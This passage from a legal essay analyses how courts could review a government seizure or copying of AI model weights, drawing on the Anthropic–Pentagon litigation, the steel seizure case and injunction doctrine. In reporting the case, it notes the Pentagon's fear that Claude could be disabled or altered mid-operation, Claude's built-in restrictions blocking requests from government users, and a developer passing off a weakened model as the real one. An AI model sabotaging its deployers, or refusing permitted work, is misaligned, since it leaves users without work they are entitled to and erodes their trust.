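Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). She held that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond first, and had gone beyond the statute. A Pentagon memo had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. By August the government no longer claimed to have evidence that the company could access a model once the Pentagon was running it. Lin refused the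 government's request for a seven-day pause because the government had identified no harm from her first injunction in the five months it had been in effect.

In that ruling, Lin also rejected Anthropic's argument that Trump's order to the agencies exceeded the president's powers, which should worry a developer planning to rely on the steel case. She thought the company had mentioned several statutes only in passing and had not shown that the president clearly lacked constitutional authority. A president has a much stronger legal basis for choosing the government's suppliers than for taking a company's property, so the argument might well succeed in a case about seized weights. But a developer would have to make it carefully, and might have only a day or two to write it.

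Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for emergency relief on 11 March, and a three-judge panel refused it four weeks later, on 8 April, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The judges accepted that the company would probably suffer some irreparable harm, because it could not recover its lost revenue even if it won. That reasoning would help a developer that could not make the government pay for copying its weights. But the judges thought the balance favoured the Pentagon when they weighed a limited financial risk to one company against "judicial management" of how the military obtained vital AI during a war.

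Government lawyers would surely quote that passage in a case about weights. The developer could answer that it was not asking the military to keep using a supplier it distrusted, and that its own loss was not only financial. This argument would be harder to make if officials said they needed the model for the fighting.

The panel agreed to expedite the case. It heard argument on 19 May, but the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists two further rounds of written argument, the last ending on 3 August. The judges ruled 2–1 for the government on 25 September, 200 days after the company sued.

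Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). He noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Anthropic and the Pentagon had also recently disagreed about whether their contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation overseas. He concluded that the Pentagon could reasonably doubt that Claude would work when needed. On the free-speech claim, the majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its views. The Pentagon had worked with Anthropic for two years while the company publicly expressed much the same views, according to the passage reprinted in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson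 dissented because she thought the statute did not authorise the supply chain risk designation.

Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October. It argued that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required (petition quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse thought the full court would probably grant it because the court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

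In the same dispute, one court granted an injunction in 17 days and the other refused relief in 28. Although both courts gave the case priority, it was still unresolved nearly nine months after the designation. If officials had copied a developer's weights on 27 February, the developer would have depended almost entirely on those first orders.

### Whether the government must give notice

The Constitution itself may require a hearing before the government copies the weights. The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking property without due process of law, which usually means giving the owner notice and a chance to respond first. If a court accepts that copying weights takes something from the developer, the government would look for an exception to this rule, and two Supreme Court cases involving drugs suggest when one applies.

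In *Calero-Toledo v. Pearson Yacht Leasing Co.* (1974), officials in Puerto Rico seized a yacht after finding marijuana aboard. They did not warn the company that owned it, which had leased the yacht out and knew nothing about the drugs. The Supreme Court allowed this, partly because anyone with advance notice could have sailed the yacht away, hidden it or destroyed it.

In *United States v. James Daniel Good Real Property* (1993), the government had seized a house in Hawaii more than four years after police found drugs there. A magistrate had approved the seizure after hearing only the government's side. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that the owner should have had notice and a hearing before the seizure, because a house cannot be moved. If officials feared that the owner would sell or damage it, they could have filed a public notice of their claim or asked for a restraining order.

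Weights look much more like the yacht. A developer with an hour's warning could send them abroad, hide a copy or delete every file it had. This complicates the argument for faster hearings, because the ease of copying and moving weights makes wrongful copying so hard to repair but also gives the government a credible reason to seize them without warning.

The danger that a developer would move its model out of the government's reach is probably smaller than it sounds. Someone who sails a yacht away keeps the only yacht from the police, but a developer that sends a copy of its weights abroad still has the copies that serve its customers. To keep the model from the government, it would have to hide or destroy those too, which would shut down its main product. More plausibly, it could hand over a slightly weakened version and claim it was the real one, or hide an unreleased model, whose absence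 no customers would notice.

In *Good*, the Court asked whether a measure milder than seizure would have protected the government, and for weights such a measure usually exists. A judge could order the developer, without warning, not to move, delete or change the files. Its executives would face contempt if they disobeyed, and they can't move a company out of the court's reach as easily as a crew can move a yacht. The ease of moving weights therefore seems to justify issuing this order without notice, but not copying the weights without notice.

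The two Anthropic courts disagreed about how urgent a case has to be before the government can skip advance notice. Lin accepted that a real risk of "asset flight", such as a suspected terrorist group emptying its accounts, can justify acting without notice, but she found no such risk here. The Pentagon tested each model before using it and decided when to install a new one, so it had time to raise its concerns with Anthropic, which could have explained that it had no access to models already in use.

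The statute before the D.C. Circuit requires advance notice but lets the Secretary delay it for an urgent national security interest. The majority found that the Pentagon had told the company promptly and then given it a fair chance to object. Anthropic (2026) told the court that Hegseth's written determination, dated 3 March, reached it on 19 March. On 4 June, three months after the original notice, the company reported receiving the government's decision on its request for reconsideration. The Pentagon can take a supplier back after three months, but if it had copied a model instead, about 90% of the model's advantage would have been gone by then, on the straight-line assumption.

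A developer that won only on its claim about notice might not gain much anyway. Lin mentioned three cases, the latest in August 2026, in which the D.C. Circuit found procedural mistakes in the designation of an organisation as a security risk. Each time, the court sent the matter back to the agency and left the designation in force. If a court treated copied weights the same way, officials could keep the copies while they held the hearing they should have held first. To prevent that, the developer would also need to win its argument that the president lacked authority, or persuade the judge that copied weights differ from designations.

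### The objections to haste

Judges have complained about being rushed in several of these cases. Justice Harlan, dissenting in the Pentagon Papers case, called the Court's handling of it "almost irresponsibly feverish". In *Dames & Moore* Justice Rehnquist said the speed was a reason to decide as little as possible. Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result in the TikTok case but admitted that, with only a few days to consider the arguments, he was less certain than he would have liked.

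On 3 May 1952 the Supreme Court took the steel case before the appeals court could decide it. Justice Burton, with Justice Frankfurter's agreement, objected in a memorandum printed with the order in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. Et Al. v. Sawyer* (1952). He wrote that a constitutional question of this kind deserved all the wisdom the judicial process could supply, that getting the answer right mattered more than getting it quickly, and that hearing from the appeals court would add little delay.

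The Anthropic litigation gives Burton some support. In March the Pentagon said the company might sabotage a model in use, and it took months of filings to establish that the Pentagon had no evidence for this. But the extra time doesn't seem to have changed many minds. Lin reached much the same result in August as in March, and the panel that refused relief in April ruled against Anthropic in September.

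Burton joined the order freezing wages but objected to a hurried final decision. His objection is a good one when a judge has already stopped the copying, because the developer then loses little by waiting for an appeals court. The delay mostly hurts the government, which can ask for a faster schedule if the emergency is real. Without such an order, Burton's assumption that little time will be lost is wrong for weights, because the developer could lose much of what it is trying to protect during a few more weeks in the appeals court.

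Judge Holtzoff of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia made a different objection when he refused the steel companies a temporary restraining order. He wrote in a footnote to his ruling that the president's power to seize plants was a question of "momentous import". He said a judge should settle it after fully exploring the law and facts, not on an application for an emergency order.

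This is right about settling the question, but a temporary restraining order only stops one side from acting for up to two weeks. Holtzoff's refusal did the steel companies little damage, but a judge who refused a developer for the same reason would in effect be deciding, without exploring the question, whether the government gets a first copy. If the judge wrongly grants the order, the government gets the weights two weeks late. That delay could be serious in a real emergency, but wrongly granting the order is usually easier to correct than wrongly refusing it.

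*Mohawk Industries v. Carpenter* (2009) makes it harder to appeal quickly. A former employee was suing a carpet maker, and the trial judge ordered the company to disclose his communications with its lawyer. The company wanted to appeal immediately, since nobody can take back a secret once an opponent has heard it. The Supreme Court said it had to wait until the case ended. If the order was wrong, an appeals court could then require a new trial without the material. A company that couldn't wait could ask for exceptional permission to appeal, or could disobey the order and appeal against the penalty.

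A government lawyer could cite *Mohawk* to show that a disclosure nobody can undo does not always justify an immediate appeal. But the Court thought a new trial would adequately protect the company, because the main danger was that the employee would use the material against it in court. A new trial would not take a copied model out of service. *Mohawk* also wouldn't prevent a developer from appealing immediately in the ordinary case, because a separate federal statute allows such an appeal when a judge grants or refuses an injunction.

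*Mohawk* would matter much more if the judge ordered the developer to give the government's experts a copy of the weights so that they could test its claims about the model. Like the order in that case, this one would concern evidence, so the developer might have to disobey it to get a prompt appeal. The developer would do better to offer the experts supervised access on its own machines.

### A sealed hearing before copying

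The most promising compromise is a closed hearing before officials copy anything, with the developer present. It could work like this:

1. The government applies to a judge in secret. The judge orders the developer, without warning, not to move, delete or change the weights, and to give the court a checksum for each copy.
2. Within two days, lawyers for both sides attend a closed hearing. The government has to say what law allows it to take the weights and why it needs them now.
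3. If the judge approves the copying, officials wait one more day so that the developer can ask an appeals court to stop it.

The first step gives the government the surprise it can fairly claim under *Calero-Toledo*, and the checksums make it harder for the developer to substitute a weaker model. The developer gets its hearing while it still has something to protect. It needs to attend in person because the Court in *Good* thought a one-sided hearing before a magistrate gave an innocent owner little protection.

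Courts can hold secret hearings this quickly. In the Pentagon Papers case, the trial judge in New York took evidence behind closed doors within three days of the government's lawsuit, and the government later gave the Supreme Court a sealed brief describing the documents it most wanted to keep secret. The company's lawyers would need security clearances, so a developer would be wise to have cleared lawyers in advance. A company already cleared for classified work, as Anthropic was, probably has such lawyers. The hearing could also focus on the president's legal authority, which both sides can argue without much secret evidence.

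On the straight-line assumption, a three-day delay would deprive the government of about 4% of the model's advantage if it turned out to be entitled to the weights. That average would understate the harm if officials needed the model to stop an attack the same day. In that case, the judge could let them use the model on the developer's own machines until the hearing. Congress set a looser rule for foreign intelligence surveillance, which the attorney general can approve in an emergency before applying to a court within seven days. That rule would work badly for weights, because there could be dozens of copies by the seventh day.

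A sealed hearing also has drawbacks for the developer. It might be unable to tell its customers or investors what was happening, and a judge working alone and in secret, with two days to decide, may be inclined to believe the Pentagon. The larger difficulty is getting the government to ask a judge at all. A president who claims inherent power to take the weights may also claim not to need a judge's permission, and Congress has passed no law that clearly requires it. Unless the developer had enough warning to sue first, any hearing would take place after the government had copied the weights.

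## Whether courts should demand more of the government

How quickly a court rules on a seizure is separate from how strictly it examines the government's claims. A developer could easily get a fast ruling without close scrutiny, or close scrutiny only after months of delay. In the Anthropic case, for instance, the D.C. Circuit expedited the hearing and then deferred to the Pentagon.

Being stricter with the government could mean three different things:

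1. a heavier burden of proof, so that officials have to establish their facts more firmly than parties to a lawsuit usually do;
2. less deference, so that judges examine a claimed emergency for themselves;
3. a clear-authorisation rule, so that officials cannot carry out an irreversible seizure unless Congress has allowed it in plain words.

Each additional demand on the government would make wrongful copying less likely, but it would also make a court more likely to block a lawful seizure in a real emergency.

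### The cost of each mistake

The law professor John Leubsdorf argued in 1978 that a judge deciding on interim relief should try to minimise the irreparable harm that a mistake could be expected to cause. Posner (1986), in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, turned the idea into a formula. The case concerned a maker of surgical staplers that had dropped its distributor. Posner, a federal appeals judge, wrote that a court should grant a preliminary injunction only if

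$$P \times H_p > (1 - P) \times H_d$$

where $P$ is the plaintiff's chance of winning at trial, $H_p$ is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the judge refuses the injunction, and $H_d$ is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge grants it. The left side is the expected cost of wrongly refusing, and the right side is the expected cost of wrongly granting. A judge can add harm to outsiders to either side.

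Suppose a developer asks for an order to stop a seizure and has a 40% chance of proving that the seizure is unlawful. The harms in this table are invented and have no units.

| What officials want to do | $H_p$ | $H_d$ | Expected loss if the judge refuses the order | Expected loss if the judge grants it | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take custody without copying | 10 | 20 | 4 | 12 | Refuse |
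| Copy the weights | 100 | 20 | 40 | 12 | Grant |
| Copy the weights, when delay could do the government lasting harm | 100 | 200 | 40 | 120 | Refuse |

Rearranging the formula shows that the judge should grant the order when the chance of winning is above $H_d/(H_p + H_d)$. This threshold is 67% when officials only take custody, 17% when they copy the weights, and 67% again when delay could do the government lasting harm. So a judge who counts the full harm from copying is much stricter with the government, without any change in the rules. But the same method favours the government if its own potential loss is large and permanent.

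In the last case a sealed copy, which a neutral custodian holds and nobody can run, might be better than either choice. Suppose it reduces the harm from a mistake to 15 for the developer, mainly from the risk of a leak, and to 30 for the government. The expected loss is then

$$0.4 \times 15 + 0.6 \times 30 = 24$$

compared with 40 for refusing the order and 120 for granting it. With these harms, the sealed copy is the best of the three whenever the developer's chance of winning is between about 26% and 92%. A judge with two days to decide would not need a precise view of the law.

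The estimate of 30 for the government's harm is based on the assumption that officials mainly fear the developer will delete or hide the model. If they need to run it this week, a sealed copy leaves that harm at 200, and its expected loss is 126, the worst of the three. Supervised use on the developer's own machines would then be a better compromise. A judge therefore needs the government to explain exactly what it would lose by waiting.

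Courts do not have to use the formula, and many would not want to. Posner said it was not a new legal standard and that judges usually cannot put numbers on the factors. *Burying (With Kindness) the Felicific Calculus of Civil Procedure* calls his efforts to quantify procedure "an abomination in theory and practice". The ordinary test is also stricter in one respect. Under *Winter*, the 2008 case about Navy sonar, a plaintiff must show that it is likely to win, so a developer with a 40% chance should lose even in the second row of the table.

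Bray (2026) argues in *Preliminary Injunctions on a Blank Slate* that the main purpose of a preliminary injunction is to stop a party from destroying the remedies a court might want to use at the end of the case, for example by demolishing a house whose ownership is in dispute. For that purpose, irreparable harm to each side matters more than the plaintiff's chance of winning. This is a proposal for how the law could work if judges started again, but it suits copied weights well. It would let a court protect the developer better by asking less of the developer rather than more of the government. Bray also warns judges against trying to prevent all harm while a case is pending, so his approach would not justify shutting down every government use of a model just to stop officials from learning about it.

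### The value of waiting

*Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein 2006) argues that regulators who don't know how large or likely an irreversible harm is can pay for an option to prevent it later. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein 2017) makes a similar case for paying a premium to keep a situation unchanged while new information comes in. In the second row of the table, the premium is the expected loss of 12 that the judge accepts by stopping the copying, which lets the judge decide later with the weights still secret. Sunstein also counts a loss as irreparable if outsiders can never know whether a repair was good enough. A developer is in that position when officials say they have deleted everything.

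Waiting is harder to justify if the government might also suffer an irreversible loss, such as an attack that the seized model could have stopped. Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, points out that every loss is irreversible in a sense, because time passes. Government lawyers could also cite his separate principle, in the 2006 article, that catastrophic risks deserve special precautions. A developer therefore has to show that copying would rule out more of the court's later choices than a short delay would.

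In the steel case, Judge Pine doubted that he needed to weigh the harms at all. He wrote that he had reached a "fixed conclusion" that the seizure was illegal and that no evidence at trial could change it. He asked why the companies should suffer irreparable damage in the meantime. This amounts to setting $P$ at 1 in Posner's formula. The right side becomes zero, so the judge should grant the order however much it harms the government.

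Few judges can be that certain in a new kind of case. The next day, five appeals judges considered the question at least serious, and three justices later voted to uphold the seizure. But even a 95% chance that the developer will win puts a judge close to Pine's position, because the potential harm to the government would have to be more than 19 times the potential harm to the developer to outweigh it.

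Pine did weigh the harms in case he was required to, and found for the companies. The government predicted a disastrous strike. Pine replied that the government was assuming that the steelworkers would strike despite the damage to national defense, that an existing labour law would fail although Truman had not tried it, and that Congress would do nothing. The steelworkers did strike, which shows that a judge who is right about the law can still be too optimistic about the emergency.

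### What officials should have to prove

In most civil cases, a party only has to show that a fact is more likely true than not. A judge could ask for more from officials who want to copy weights, such as clear and convincing evidence that they need a copy.

Nineteenth-century precedent supports requiring officials to prove an emergency. In *United States v. Russell* (1871), a case about three river steamers the Army took during the Civil War, the Supreme Court said that an emergency can justify taking private property but that officials must first show that it exists. In *Sawyer v. United States Steel Co.* (1952), the five judges who suspended Pine's injunction relied on that passage. In *Mitchell v. Harmony* (1852), the Supreme Court upheld a personal judgment against an Army officer who had seized a wagon train during the Mexican War, because there had been no emergency. Congress later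 paid the judgment for him.

The government could probably have met a heavier burden of proof in 1952. Defense Secretary Robert Lovett swore that 84% of the country's output of certain alloy steels went into military products, that 35% of another kind of steel went into ammunition, and that 80% of that ammunition was going to Korea. The companies filed nothing to contradict him. The government still lost, because the Court held that Truman had no legal authority for the seizure, and evidence about steel could not supply it. A heavier burden would likewise do little for a developer whose main argument is about the president's powers.

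Demanding stronger proof can also mean counting the same harm twice. A judge who has already put the developer's harm at 100 instead of 10 because copying is permanent has no obvious reason to raise the standard of proof on the same ground. The higher standard might still help judges who don't calculate the harms and might otherwise overlook the difference. In the third row of the table, however, it could lead to the more harmful mistake.

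A better version would keep the ordinary standard and put the burden on officials for the facts that only they know. They would have to show why access on the developer's machines would not be enough, how many copies they need, who could use the copies and how they would protect them.

### How far judges should accept claims of emergency

Judges defer to defense officials partly because officials know secrets that judges do not, and partly because people may die if a judge wrongly rejects a warning. Both are good reasons to usually accept an official's judgment about how serious a threat is.

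Courts have much weaker reasons to accept officials' claim that they need their own copy of the weights than to accept their claims about a foreign enemy. Whether they need a copy depends largely on how the model works, which the developer's engineers probably understand better than the Pentagon does. A judge could ask an expert with a security clearance whether the government could do the same work through a secure connection to the developer's machines, without questioning anything officials say about the enemy.

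Courts should defer even less to officials' promises to safeguard the copies, because officials who understand a threat well may not know where their own data has gone, as in the Social Security case.

Even the dissenters in the steel case did not say courts must accept whatever a president calls an emergency. Chief Justice Fred Vinson assumed, without deciding, that a court could review Truman's finding of an emergency, then concluded that nothing in the evidence undermined it. His approach would allow a judge to examine an emergency closely while giving officials the benefit of the doubt about facts they are best placed to know.

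### Clear permission from Congress

The best recent support for a clear-authorisation rule is *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). The Supreme Court held 6–3 that a 1977 statute that lets a president "regulate" imports during a declared emergency did not authorise tariffs. President Trump had used the statute to tax imports from nearly every country.

Only three justices, Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett, relied on the major questions doctrine, under which a president who claims an extraordinary power under a statute must show that the statute clearly grants it. They refused to make an exception for emergency statutes. Roberts quoted Justice Robert Jackson's warning from the steel case that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies", and noted that dozens of emergencies declared under the 1977 law were still in force, the oldest for more than four decades.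 Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson reached the same result by reading the statute in the ordinary way and thought the doctrine unnecessary.

A developer could argue that the case for requiring Congress to speak clearly first is stronger when a president copies model weights than when a president imposes a tariff, because the government can refund a tariff but nobody can reliably take back a copy. Justice Kavanaugh predicted in dissent that refunds would be a "mess", since some importers might have passed the cost on to their customers, but a refund at least returns the money that officials took.

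Roberts also objected that, on the government's reading, only a veto-proof majority in Congress could restrain the president. Kavanaugh disagreed, because either house can refuse to approve the money a policy needs. But neither overriding a veto nor refusing funds would remove copies of model weights that officials had hidden or lost track of. A court could reasonably think that Congress would not use a vague word to delegate a decision it could never fully reverse.

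However, none of the justices relied on permanence. Roberts stressed that the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, that no president had used the 1977 law for tariffs, and that the sums were enormous. The government itself cited trade agreements that could be worth $15 trillion. One company's files might look small by comparison, although a president taking a frontier model would be at least as new as the tariffs were.

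National security is a bigger obstacle. Kavanaugh, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito, thought the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs. He cited *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), in which the Court read a law that allowed "necessary and appropriate force", but did not mention detention, as permission to detain an American citizen captured with the Taliban. Roberts rejected the exception for tariffs but acknowledged that presidents have some foreign-affairs powers of their own. A defense department would say it needed the weights to exercise one of those powers. The developer would reply that taking an American company's property inside the United States is a domestic act, as it was in 1952.

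Thomas's separate dissent might help the developer. He thought Congress could freely delegate the power to tax imports because that power did not involve setting the rules for depriving people of life, liberty or property. Taking a company's weights comes much closer to that.

A clear-authorisation rule therefore seems reasonable as a way of reading statutes. It would make a judge hesitate before deciding that "materials" in the Defense Production Act includes model weights. A developer might not need a special rule for irreversible seizures to show that the term excludes weights, because Kagan's ordinary reading could support the same conclusion.

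### Whether permanence can change the president's powers

The rule is harder to defend when a president relies on inherent power, because there is no statute for the court to interpret. To help the developer in such a case, the court would have to say that a president might have the power to seize a steel mill but not to copy a file, because the copying is permanent.

A logical objection is that whether a power exists cannot depend on whether anyone can undo its effects. The steel seizure was unlawful even though it was easy to reverse, and a lawful military order can permanently destroy a building. Brooks (2023) makes a related criticism of interim relief. He argues that a court's uncertainty cannot change the law that governs a case, and that current doctrine is wrong to let judges weigh harms as though it could. But he also argues that judges should consider the option value of each choice,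 since they will be able to reconsider it later. Permanence can therefore affect interim relief without affecting whether the seizure is legal.

The objection is convincing if presidential power works as Justice Black described it in the steel case, where he asked only which law gave Truman his authority. It is weaker if an emergency can itself create the power. Justice Clark thought that where Congress has laid down no procedure, a president's power to act depends on how grave the situation is. If necessity creates the power, necessity should also limit it. Officials did not need to copy the model if they could have used it on the developer's machines, and they no longer need a copy once the emergency ends. Permanence matters on this theory because a permanent copy is likely to outlast the need for it.

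The most developed defense of emergency seizure is Vinson's dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's steel decision. Vinson argued that Truman had acted "only to save the situation until Congress could act", not that a president could do anything in an emergency. He compared the seizure to a judicial stay and stressed that government possession was temporary. Truman had also promised to accept whatever Congress decided.

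One of Vinson's examples was President Taft's withdrawal of federal oil lands from sale in 1909. A statute allowed the sales, but private buyers were acquiring the lands so quickly that none would be left within months. Taft withdrew the lands to preserve the oil until Congress could consider a new law, and Congress could have put them back on sale the next day. The Supreme Court upheld his order in *United States v. Midwest Oil Co.* (1915).

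That reasoning would support a president who ordered a developer not to delete its weights or send them abroad. It might support making a sealed copy if the originals were in danger. But it gives little support to loading a model onto government servers, training it and distributing the results, because Congress could not undo those steps if it disagreed. The government could answer that some emergencies can be resolved only by using the model. That would be a fair argument for using it during the emergency, preferably where the developer could observe officials, but not for keeping a copy indefinitely.

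A court can therefore be stricter without creating a special constitutional rule for weights. It can make officials prove why they need a copy, test that claim for itself, read statutes cautiously and prefer interim orders that keep the weights sealed. If the Constitution gives a president the power to take the weights, that power remains even though copying is permanent.

### What Congress could enact

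Congress could protect developers better by granting a narrow power to take weights than by saying nothing. Justice Clark relied on *Little v. Barreme* (1804), in which Congress had allowed the seizure of American ships sailing to French ports. A ship sailing from a French port was seized under the president's instructions, and the Court held the instructions invalid because Congress had authorised something narrower. A statute on model weights could limit a president in the same way. A president who went beyond it would be acting against Congress's will, which is the weakest position in Justice Jackson's scheme.

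The statute could make a sealed hearing compulsory before any copying, and require separate permission to train the model further or distil it.

Tariff laws offer some examples of how to write the limits. One caps an emergency import charge at 15% and 150 days, and others require an investigation or public hearings first. A time limit works well for a tariff because officials can just stop collecting it. If permission to hold a model's weights expires, somebody still has to find and delete the copies. The most important limits would therefore have to apply before officials received the files, for example by allowing the files only on listed machines that keep outside logs.

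Congress could also remove the doubt about payment by letting a developer recover compensation even if the president had no authority for the seizure, and by setting a minimum sum for each copy that officials failed to disclose. Posner explained that certainty of payment matters more than precision, because a court that has trouble measuring damages is as likely to award too much as too little, while a plaintiff who cannot collect always gets too little.

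A ban on spending could back up a court's ban on use. Kavanaugh mentioned two earlier examples in his tariff dissent, a ban on paying to move detainees from Guantánamo Bay to the United States and the Boland Amendment, which stopped some agencies from helping the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. Congress could similarly forbid agencies to spend money on running weights that officials had obtained without a court order. (Such bans are not foolproof. Officials in the Reagan administration secretly got around the Boland Amendment.)

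Following a required procedure need not take a president long. In the steel case, Clark pointed to a provision of the Selective Service Act that let a president place a compulsory order with a factory and seize the factory if the owner failed to deliver. The government had used a similar procedure in the First World War, when it served a compulsory order on a Pennsylvania enamelling company on 13 September 1918 and seized its plant the same day. A version of the Selective Service provision is still in force, but it fits model weights badly. It covers products for the armed forces and lets the government run a plant to make them, which is different from copying the plant's most valuable files.

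Passing a new law would be difficult, since a president who wanted the power to take weights could veto limits on it. Congress has some leverage because the Defense Production Act has an expiry date, and a president who wants it renewed might accept limits in exchange. Asking for legislation would also be risky for developers. If Congress explicitly authorised seizures but dropped the safeguards during negotiations, a developer would lose its best argument against the president and would be left mostly with the Fourth Amendment and a claim for money.
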